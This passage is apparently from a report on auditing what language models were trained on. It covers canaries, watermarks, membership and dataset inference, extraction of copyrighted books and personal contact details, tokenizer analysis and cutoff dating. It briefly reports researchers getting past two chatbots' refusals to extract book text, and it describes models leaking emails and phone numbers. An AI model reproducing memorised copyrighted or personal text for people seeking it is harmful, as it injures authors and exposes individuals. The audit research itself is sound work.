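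In experiments on small models, Wei and colleagues found that marking more documents made the watermark easier to detect, up to about 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because the losses on unseen strings then varied less. The watermark was weaker when there was more training data and stronger when the model was larger.

Wei and colleagues tested a large model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. The data contain many hashes, which are random-looking strings of letters and digits that a program computes from a file. They compared the model's loss on these hashes with its loss on freshly generated ones. At a false positive rate below 5%, they could reliably detect hashes that occurred about 90 times or more. One long hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but left weak traces because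 the repeats were all in the same document.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They used another language model to write passages of odd text, called traps, and inserted them into 7,500 books. A partner team trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, including the books, and went through each trap's text twice during training. The table gives the AUC for telling these traps from similar passages that were not in the training data, using a reference model to correct the loss.

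| Length of trap | 1 copy in the book | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest trap, repeated 1,000 times, came near a useful level of detection, and few novelists would accept that many copies of a 100-token nonsense string in a book. Meeus and colleagues see more promise for online publishers, who can hide a trap across many pages. The publisher with 20 numbers, each seen once, would therefore probably find nothing. It would do better to plant one long string in hundreds of articles and rank it against many alternatives.

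As Zhang and colleagues note, the copyright traps study has no rank test, so it gives no bound on the rate of false accusations. A publisher could easily add a rank test by generating a thousand traps, planting one chosen at random, and keeping the rest for comparison.

### Watermarks in ordinary wording

Rights holders may prefer a mark made of normal prose. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) had a language model rephrase each document several times. Each version slightly favours a different random set of words, determined by a secret key. The owner publishes one version, keeps the others private, and later checks whether the audited model predicts the public version better than the private ones.

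Rastogi and colleagues tested this by training an existing 1-billion-parameter model on another 6.7 billion tokens. These included four benchmarks (sets of exam questions for models), each of which appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. The test gave p-values between 0.0000066 and 0.0007, while ordinary membership scores on the same texts did no better than chance. The test does better because it pairs versions of the same document and adds up small differences over a whole benchmark.

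*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) reports that STAMP sometimes raised more false alarms than its stated rate allows when run with many random keys on models that had not seen the data. One possible reason is that STAMP replaces the rank test with a t-test, a standard test of whether an average difference is zero, which treats the documents as independent. If the documents all share a key and the model happens to assign high probability to that key's words, the test counts this one coincidence as separate evidence from each document.

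Huang and colleagues designed a watermark that has a proven bound on its false positive rate and requires access only to a model's text output. They list fairly common words in a dataset and draw 250 pairs of them at random as a secret key. A language model then edits the dataset lightly so that the words in each secret pair appear together more often. To test a model, the auditor asks it for 20,000 new exam questions and counts the secret pairs whose words appear together more often than a set threshold. Suppose a tenth of all possible pairs pass that threshold. About 25 of the 250 secret pairs should then pass by chance, and 40 or more would pass in only about two of every thousand random draws of the key. This calculation holds for any model that wasn't trained on the dataset, because its outputs can't depend on the key.

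Four open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters were fine-tuned on watermarked questions from three benchmarks, with five runs for each combination of model and benchmark. At a 5% false positive rate, the test detected the watermark in 58 of the 60 runs. It also worked when the watermarked questions made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. These experiments cover only fine-tuning, and a dataset's share of pretraining data would usually be far smaller.

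Marks in visible wording also weaken the independence assumption, because readers can quote the marked passages. A model trained on long quotations from the published version may favour that version even if it was not trained on the original document.

### The order of exam questions

If a benchmark's creators shuffled its questions before publishing them, every order was equally likely to be published, so auditors can use the published order as they would a planted string. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) tests whether a model gives the published order a higher probability than random reorderings. A more sensitive version splits the benchmark into blocks, compares the published order with the average reordering in each block, and combines the differences in a t-test. The t-test makes the stated false positive rate approximate, though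 close for large samples.

Oren and colleagues trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens mixed with ten shuffled benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies of a benchmark.

The guarantee does not hold if the published order was not random. A creator may have sorted the questions by topic or put near-duplicates side by side, and a model may assign such an order a higher probability without having seen it. This happened with MMLU, a collection of 57 exams. The test flagged 14 of its files on two models that could not have trained on them, since one was older than MMLU and the other was trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues excluded those files and no longer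 treated the combined result for the rest as proof.

Oren and colleagues also ran the test on existing open models. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. But they ran almost 40 tests, so there was about a 4% chance that at least one p-value would be that low by accident, and they advise caution. The same problem applies to canaries. If 1,000 publishers each test a model that wasn't trained on their work, at a false positive rate of 1%, about ten will get a false positive.

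Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can defeat the test by shuffling the questions again before training. Training on the questions one at a time would have a similar effect. Both practices make the test miss real contamination without making false accusations more likely.

### Comparing whole collections

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection, such as an author's books, rather than testing each passage separately. Pooling a thousand passages can give convincing evidence even when a membership score is only slightly better than guessing on one. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, the owner supplies suspect texts and comparable texts that were never public. An arbiter with access to the model's loss computes 52 membership scores for each text. The arbiter uses half of the texts to learn which combination of scores best separates the two groups, then runs a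 t-test on the other half to check whether the separation holds.

On Pythia models, this method separated training texts from held-out texts in all 20 parts of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. It gave no false positives when both groups came from held-out text. But those texts were split at random, whereas a real author would have to compare finished books with drafts. The t-test may then detect the difference in polish or the model's exposure to reviews of the books. In that case, its p-value is no longer a false positive rate for training on the books. A newspaper could avoid the difference in polish by holding back a random tenth of its articles from the start, but other sites would still quote only the published articles.

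Because owners rarely have suitable held-out texts, *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses a language model to write imitations of the owner's work. It then corrects for the remaining differences between real and synthetic text, because even slight mismatches inflate false positives. The published texts were not chosen at random from a set that included the imitations, so the method cannot guarantee its false positive rate as a canary test can.

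### Random strings already on the web

The hashes that Wei and colleagues found in BLOOM's data suggest a way to test texts that nobody marked in advance. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) look for strings in a suspect dataset that were generated by a known random process, such as hashes, cryptocurrency addresses and the serial numbers in some computer code. For each string, they generate 127 alternatives in the same format and place them in the same surrounding text. If the model has not seen the real strings, each should be equally likely to take any of the 128 ranks. The test measures how far the ranks depart from this even spread.

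With 100 identifiers per dataset, Rossi and colleagues correctly flagged every training set they tried on three Pythia models and one OLMo model, with p-values of about 0.003 or less. They flagged nothing in seven checks on held-out sets, where the lowest p-value was 0.066. Seven checks are weak evidence, since a test with a false positive rate of one third would pass them all about 6% of the time. The stronger reason to trust the method is that the generated strings are as likely as the originals.

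The test's false positive rate is reliable only if the generated strings match the format of the originals exactly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings that differed in details such as upper and lower case, the test produced false positives. The test can also mislead because people copy hashes. Wei and colleagues mention that the hash of an empty file appears in error messages and code, so a model may have memorised it without having trained on the suspect dataset. An auditor should therefore prefer identifiers that appear nowhere else on the web.

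Rossi and colleagues tested their method only on open models, where they could check the answers. It needs log-probabilities and suits code and technical forums best. Ordinary web pages sometimes contain a hash in an image's file name, but a novel or a medicine leaflet usually has none.

### Removal, late starts and what a detection proves

Apart from the question-order test and natural identifiers, the tests with a known false positive rate require the data's owner to act before publication. A newspaper that starts planting strings in its articles today can test whether future models were trained on those articles, but it cannot use this method on articles it has already published.

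Developers may also remove the strings, often without meaning to. Many delete duplicates from their data, and a canary works by repetition. Meeus and colleagues argue that most developers compare whole documents, which would not remove a trap repeated across otherwise different pages. Deleting repeated passages would remove it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, to avoid this, but concedes that a developer who knows about the traps and wants to remove them probably can. Filters for low-quality text may also remove traps, especially those made of random characters, although the filters that Meeus and colleagues considered did not catch theirs. Removing the strings doesn't raise the false positive rate, but the possibility makes a negative result very weak evidence that the developer left the text out.

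A positive result shows that the string reached the model, either from the owner's page or from a copy that kept it. If the product can search the web, the auditor must also rule out that it looked the page up during the test. Even then, the result shows only that the text was in the training data. Suppose the Slovene health ministry had hidden random strings in its leaflets before 2022, and the chatbot's model now ranks them far higher than chance would explain. The ministry could then show that the developer had trained on text from the leaflets that gave the old dose, but not that this text caused the chatbot's answer.

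## Extraction: recovering training text from a model

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data word for word, or nearly so. A publisher can try this with its articles even if it planted no random strings in them. Extraction can work with text-only access, and a judge can check the result by comparing the output with the original.

### Ways to extract a text

An auditor who already has the text can give the model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues with the rest. The usual test uses the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage as the prompt. The test suits base models, but chatbots tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the test as generally ineffective on them.

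An auditor with no particular text in mind can have the model generate a large amount of text and look for matches in a large collection of documents. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) traces this approach to a 2021 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, who recovered training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 and used membership scores to pick out likely matches. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), such early studies treated the public internet as a stand-in for the training data and checked candidates by hand with Google. In 2023 Milad Nasr and others automated the search and extracted gigabytes of training data from various models. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and their longest match from ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters long.

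To recover a long work, an auditor can give the model the work's opening words and then repeatedly ask it to continue. The output will differ from the original in small ways, such as a changed word or a skipped line, so the comparison has to tolerate these differences without counting chance resemblances as matches.

### How many samples it takes

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different continuation each time. Let *q* be the probability that one sample reproduces the target exactly. If the samples are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so

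chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

To make this chance at least *p*, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) works out, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.01, 100 samples have a 63% chance of at least one success, and reaching a 90% chance takes 230 samples. If *q* is 0.001, reaching a 90% chance takes 2,302 samples.

Older studies made a single attempt with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) showed that this can underestimate how much training text can be extracted. If a model is almost certain of every token in a passage except one, where it gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong token 45%, greedy decoding will fail every time, but about 40% of random samples will reproduce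 the passage.

The probability *q* is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, which ties it to the loss. For a continuation of 50 tokens, sampled directly from the model's probabilities,

*q* = exp(−50 × loss)

If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.105 and *q* is about 0.5%. The dosing paragraph in the earlier invented example had a loss of about 2.3, which makes *q* roughly 1 in 10^50. Suppose training on the leaflet had lowered that loss from 2.36 to 2.30. The model would then be 20 times as likely to produce the paragraph as before. A membership test might detect the difference, but the paragraph would still not appear in any realistic number of samples.

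Membership tests and extraction measure different things. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) explain that a membership test depends on how far training raised a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. They prove that a limit on one does not limit the other. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that a text's vulnerability to membership inference does not directly correlate with its risk of extraction.

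An auditor with full log-probabilities can compute *q* without generating anything. With text-only access, the auditor has to generate samples and count the matches. If none of 230 samples matches, the auditor can say with 90% confidence that *q* is below 1% for that prompt and those settings, though another prompt might still extract the text.

### Why a long match is strong evidence

Each additional word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so the chance of an accidental match falls quickly with length. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

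*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) checked for accidental matches by testing books published after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. It counts a 50-token continuation as extracted if *q* is at least 0.001. In one 2025 novel, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of roughly 62,000 passages had a *q* as high as 10^−15.

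Zhang and colleagues reject this kind of comparison with other texts as a way to measure a false positive rate. Their objection matters more for membership tests, where a small error in the baseline can make the result unreliable because the test has to detect a small shift in the loss. Here the baseline could be wrong by a factor of a billion and the unseen passages would still fall well short of the threshold. For a long and distinctive passage, the auditor therefore doesn't need the second model that is missing in membership inference.

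A long match can still mislead an auditor about where the model got the text if the passage is widely quoted. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced a few passages, among them verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had very likely trained on those passages in other sources. An auditor who wants to show that a developer used a particular book should choose passages that aren't quoted elsewhere.

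As with canaries, the auditor must also make sure the chatbot didn't look the text up on the web or in a database. This means testing the model with its search tools switched off, which an ordinary user often can't do.

The prompt may also have supplied the text. If a chatbot repeats a sentence on request, this shows only that it can follow instructions. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) is a less obvious case. It fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, tested them on 81 books, and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the two book studies discussed below, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over a hundred outputs for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, from which a good model could rebuild short phrases.

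For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its own passage for more than 20 words. The study also did not run its procedure on books published after the models' training. Cooper accepts the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as genuine. The study therefore shows that fine-tuned models can reproduce memorised text, but its coverage figures do not show how much. Cooper published the critique because people planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite those figures. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out formal conditions for valid evidence of extraction, partly to help courts assess such claims.

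### Books in open-weight models

Researchers can measure extraction more exactly on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 of them on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, took a 100-token passage at each step, and computed the probability that the model, given the first half, would produce the second. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one second half whose probability reaches a chosen threshold.

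The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books in training. All three models trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Coverage at *q* ≥ 1% | Coverage at *q* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
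| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B generated almost the whole of *Harry Potter* from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages from the same model. Most of the 200 books tested showed little or no memorisation in most models, and the heavily memorised ones were often popular. An average over a whole collection is therefore a poor guide to any one book, and a rights holder has to test its own books.

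The amount an auditor recovers also depends on the length of the prompt, and the standard test can miss most of what a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with the standard 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

### Books in closed models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four closed models in August and September 2025. They chose thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, and gave each model only a short passage from the beginning of each book. If the model continued the passage roughly correctly, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get past these models' safeguards.

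To score the output, Ahmed and colleagues find every run of words that it shares with the book, in the same order. They join runs separated by at most two words and discard any that are still shorter than 20 words. They then join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and keep only blocks with at least 100 matching words. The score, near-verbatim recall, is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

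For example, if the output matches 60 words of the book, changes one, and matches the next 50, the measure combines the two matches into one block of 110 matching words and counts it. A 60-word match on its own would not count. The measure is therefore strict and misses some genuine extraction.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* differed widely:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
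|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words, far more than chance could explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most attempts on the books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

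The table does not rank the models by how much they memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter because it refused to continue, but a more intensive procedure recovered further text. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on a newer model.

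As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and no model could continue its opening. Nor could any model continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3 and that the developers may well have had in their data. The test therefore could not distinguish a book that was certainly not in the training data from one that may have been there but was not memorised.

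Some of the output followed a book's plot without matching its text. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and events, yet its near-verbatim recall was 0%. Such imitation may matter to copyright lawyers, but it is poor evidence that the book was in the training data, because reviews and fan pages describe the same characters and events.

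### Email addresses and telephone numbers

Extraction can also reveal personal details in ordinary documents. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) compared extraction with membership tests on Pythia models. The membership tests scored a document by how closely samples from the model resembled the document's real continuation, or each other. On MIMIR, which has no date gap, a blind baseline reached an AUC of 0.646. Adding the strongest sampling score raised the AUC by 0.009, which was within the margin of error.

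Maricato then took 500 training documents that contained an email address or a telephone number. For each, he gave the model the text just before the address or number and drew 32 samples. He counted a document as leaked if at least one sample contained the exact address or number and the model did not also produce it after text from an unrelated document. The second condition excludes addresses and numbers that the model would output regardless of the prompt.

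The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked the details in 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6%. The rate was 35.8% where the preceding text was code, markup or configuration, and 12.1% where it was prose. A model with 410 million parameters leaked the details in 5.6% of the documents. The average membership score did not reveal the 83 leaks, because a strong effect on a few documents hardly changes the average.

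The control does not rule out every guess. If the preceding text names an employee and a company, a model may work out the address from the usual pattern, and replacing that text with an unrelated one would remove this clue too. Telephone numbers are harder to guess, yet the largest model leaked 9.5% of them. The experiment covers only open models, so these rates cannot be applied to closed ones, which may also filter personal details out of their answers.

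### Song lyrics in court

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over nine German songs, according to AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word when asked simple questions.

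On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data, according to Klos (2025) in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, so the court did not need the model's outputs to establish this. The parties disagreed about whether the model had memorised the lyrics. In a press release quoted in HODL FM's *ChatGPT violated German authors rights*, the court used the same argument from length that researchers use, reasoning that the lyrics were too long and complex for the outputs to match them by coincidence.

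The court then held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in retrievable form, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights store only numerical values. OpenAI appealed, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The same regional court ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, on 31 July 2026 (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again held that a model contains a work if one can extract the original from it, and compared this to how a JPEG or MP3 file stores a compressed copy. A British court had taken the opposite view in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

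If a developer did deny training on some lyrics, outputs like those in the GEMA case would be strong evidence that it had, provided the chatbot had not looked the lyrics up. The outputs would not show where the developer got the lyrics, since many websites carry the words of well-known songs.

### What success and failure show

When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that neither the prompt nor a search tool supplied, an auditor can treat it as proved that the passage was in the training data. This doesn't prove that the rest of the work was there too. Ahmed and colleagues claim that the whole book was in the training data for only the four books they recovered almost completely.

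Failing to extract a text doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on *Sandman Slim* but can reproduce almost none of it. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that about 90% of training sequences are only partly memorised. The model predicts many of the tokens in such a sequence correctly but ranks a wrong token first at one or more points. Greedy decoding outputs the wrong token, and the rest of the passage may then never appear. Chen and Shokri could recover some sequences in which one or two of ten tokens were wrong, using log-probabilities and a second model for comparison. An auditor with text-only access can't use that method, and may also be unable to tell whether the model hasn't memorised the text or a filter has blocked it.

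A successful extraction, like a detected canary, does not explain a model's behaviour. Even if the Slovene chatbot's model reproduced the old leaflet, the chatbot might be giving patients the old dose for another reason. The model could also have learned the old dose from hundreds of web pages without being able to reproduce any of them, in which case extraction would recover none of the pages that caused the wrong answer.

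## Estimating the make-up of the training data

To estimate proportions, such as the share of Slovene medical text that dates from before 2022, auditors need evidence that depends on the training data as a whole. Many developers publish a file that contains some of this evidence.

### Reading the tokenizer

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Developers of closed models often publish theirs so that customers can calculate what a request will cost. Most use byte-pair encoding. The developer takes a sample of text, splits it into single bytes (roughly, letters), merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, and *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used that order to work out what the sample contained.

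Suppose a sample held only English and Slovene, with a share *s* of Slovene, and the first three merges were *th*, *je* and *in*. The auditor counts letter pairs in English and Slovene texts of their own. These counts, per 1,000 pairs, are invented:

| Pair | English | Slovene |
|---|---|---|
| *th* | 30 | 0 |
| *je* | 2 | 22 |
| *in* | 16 | 6 |
| *na* | 4 | 18 |

Each merge means that one pair was at least as frequent in the mixture as every other pair left at that step:

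- *th* came before *je*, so 30(1 − *s*) ≥ 2(1 − *s*) + 22*s*, which gives *s* ≤ 0.56.
- *je* came before *in*, so 2(1 − *s*) + 22*s* ≥ 16(1 − *s*) + 6*s*, which gives *s* ≥ 0.467.
- *in* came before *na*, so 16(1 − *s*) + 6*s* ≥ 4(1 − *s*) + 18*s*, which gives *s* ≤ 0.5.

Slovene therefore made up between 46.7% and 50% of the sample. Had it made up 40%, *in* would have come before *je*.

With more categories, each with an unknown share α, every merge gives inequalities of the same form:

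the sum, over categories, of α × count of the merged pair ≥ the sum, over categories, of α × count of any other pair

The auditor's texts differ from the developer's, so some inequalities will conflict. A linear program finds the shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. Converted from their squared errors into percentage points, the typical error per category was:

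| Mixture | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 10 languages | 0.015 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 |
| 5 kinds of English text, such as books and web pages | 1.3 |
| 10 languages, with web text in the tokenizer's sample and Wikipedia text in the auditor's | 1.7 |
| 10 languages, random guess | 12 |

The fourth row is closest to an outsider's position, because an outsider doesn't know which sources the developer sampled. An error of 1.7 points hardly matters for English, but it could be larger than the entire share of a small language such as Slovene.

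They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated make-up of its sample |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% text in other languages than English |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% text in other languages than English |
| Mistral Nemo | 46.6% text in other languages than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code, 38.8% English, 3.7% other languages |

These figures describe the sample that trained the tokenizer, and the model's own training data may be quite different. Meta reported that about 82% of the data for its first Llama model came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. For the Llama tokenizer, Hayase and colleagues estimated 11.3% web pages and 23.1% books, and they suspect that Meta trained it on a separate, book-heavy sample. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5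 tokenizer, so those merges contain no information about Meta's data. Auditors can't use this method if the developer keeps the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did from Claude 3 on.

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) still gives this as its representative example of inferring a mixture from outside. It also describes Data Proportion Detection, which estimates the training mix by taking the mix of texts a model generates and correcting it with a fitted rule for how training shares affect performance. That would avoid the tokenizer problem. But post-training changes what a chatbot writes, so the mix of its answers may reveal little about its pretraining data.

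### Rare tokens and the websites behind them

A tokenizer can also contain traces of individual websites. A rare string becomes a token only if some source repeats it often enough, whereas a common word becomes a token whatever the sample contains. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced tests for whether a given dataset was in the sample. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) improved on them by measuring how much of a website's text falls on rare tokens. The auditor compares this share with the share under tokenizers trained without the website. Auditors cannot train comparison versions of a closed model, but they can train a tokenizer in minutes on ordinary processors.

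On 4,133 websites, the test's AUC rose from 0.750 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.875 with 200,000, about the size of GPT-4o's. With the larger vocabulary, the test identified 36.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, which is far better than most membership tests on models. Merge order, which is very informative about languages, did not improve the results. The auditor needs to know how the developer trained the tokenizer and to have similar data, and Jain and colleagues tested only one public collection of web text.

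The best-known rare tokens are Chinese. GPT-4o's tokenizer, which GPT-5 also uses, has about 1,660 tokens of more than two Chinese characters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified 46.6% of them as spam, mostly from gambling and pornography sites, in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. GPT-4's tokenizer had no such spam tokens.

They also tried to estimate a token's rough frequency from its rank in the list, since frequency falls with rank along a fairly regular curve in public datasets. In the public dataset mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was spam, while the true figure was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they started from the rank of one pornographic actress's name and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name was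 at position 181,497, close to its real position of 185,946. The estimate therefore fits the tokenizer if the rest of OpenAI's sample resembled the Pile, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that.

An estimate based on the tokenizer may still be wrong about the data the model was trained on. When asked to repeat Chinese tokens, GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of the normal tokens but only 54% of the spam tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suppose that the spam was in the pretraining data but absent from later training. The developer could also have built the tokenizer first and then cleaned the data before pretraining.

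OpenAI's release of the gpt-oss weights in August 2025 helped to separate these possibilities. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, code and general knowledge. The weights, however, include a vector for each token, which training adjusts. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 analysis, picked out about 50 Chinese tokens with unusually long vectors and asked GPT-5 and other models to translate each one four times. GPT-5 receives each of these phrases as a single unit, so it cannot work out the meaning from the characters. It translated 18 of them correctly every time, which is good evidence that its training data included those phrases at some stage.

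A commenter objected that many factors affect the length of a vector. This weakens the method for choosing candidates more than it weakens the translation test. The source of the phrases is much less certain. Models did better on phrases with more search hits on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Some of the phrases appear there in spam and others in lists of terms for moderators to block, so GPT-5 may have learned the name of an adult website from one of those lists.

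### Dating the data

Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data. In the Slovene case, a 2025 cutoff would suggest that the training data included the new dose, but data with a recent cutoff can still be mostly old.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured models' effective cutoffs for Wikipedia using 5,000 heavily edited pages. They collected a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, computed how well a model predicted each version, and averaged the results by month. The month with the best predictions is the model's effective cutoff. Comparing versions of the same page keeps the subject constant, unlike the membership tests that compared old articles with new ones.

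Models trained on the Pile best predicted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The RedPajama models best predicted versions from mid-2019, even though their data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from before 2023. Web crawls pick up old copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. Excluding a site doesn't help much. The developer of one Falcon model left out Wikipedia's own address, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

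The method gave stable results with as few as 100 pages, so an auditor could apply it to archived Slovene pages about medicines, but it needs log-probabilities. For text-only access, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and a statistical procedure to find the dates at which a model's answers suddenly get worse.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in accuracy |
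|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The June 2024 date is from OpenAI's model card; Pęzik and colleagues list July.

They suggest that two drops may reflect two phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine developers show a drop in the same eight days of February 2023. It seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that the web holds less text about later events, than that nine companies all stopped collecting data in the same week. Post-training could also cause a drop, because a developer can teach a model to decline questions about events whether or not it has seen the news. Claude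 Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after its last drop.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) controls better for question difficulty. It compared forecasts on questions resolved before and after each model's cutoff. GPT-5.1's errors jumped at September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's at January 2025, while human forecasters found both sets of questions about equally hard.

The apparent cutoff date also depends on the subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models about monthly economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions in the United States. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on these questions fell to chance after mid-2021, about two years before its final drop on news. Asking a model what it knows is no substitute for testing it. GPT-5 picked the right answer to 76% of the questions that simple guessing rules could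 not solve, but claimed to know only 38% of the answers overall. A model may also know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), and only its release date is a firm limit on how recent its knowledge can be.

### Text from other models

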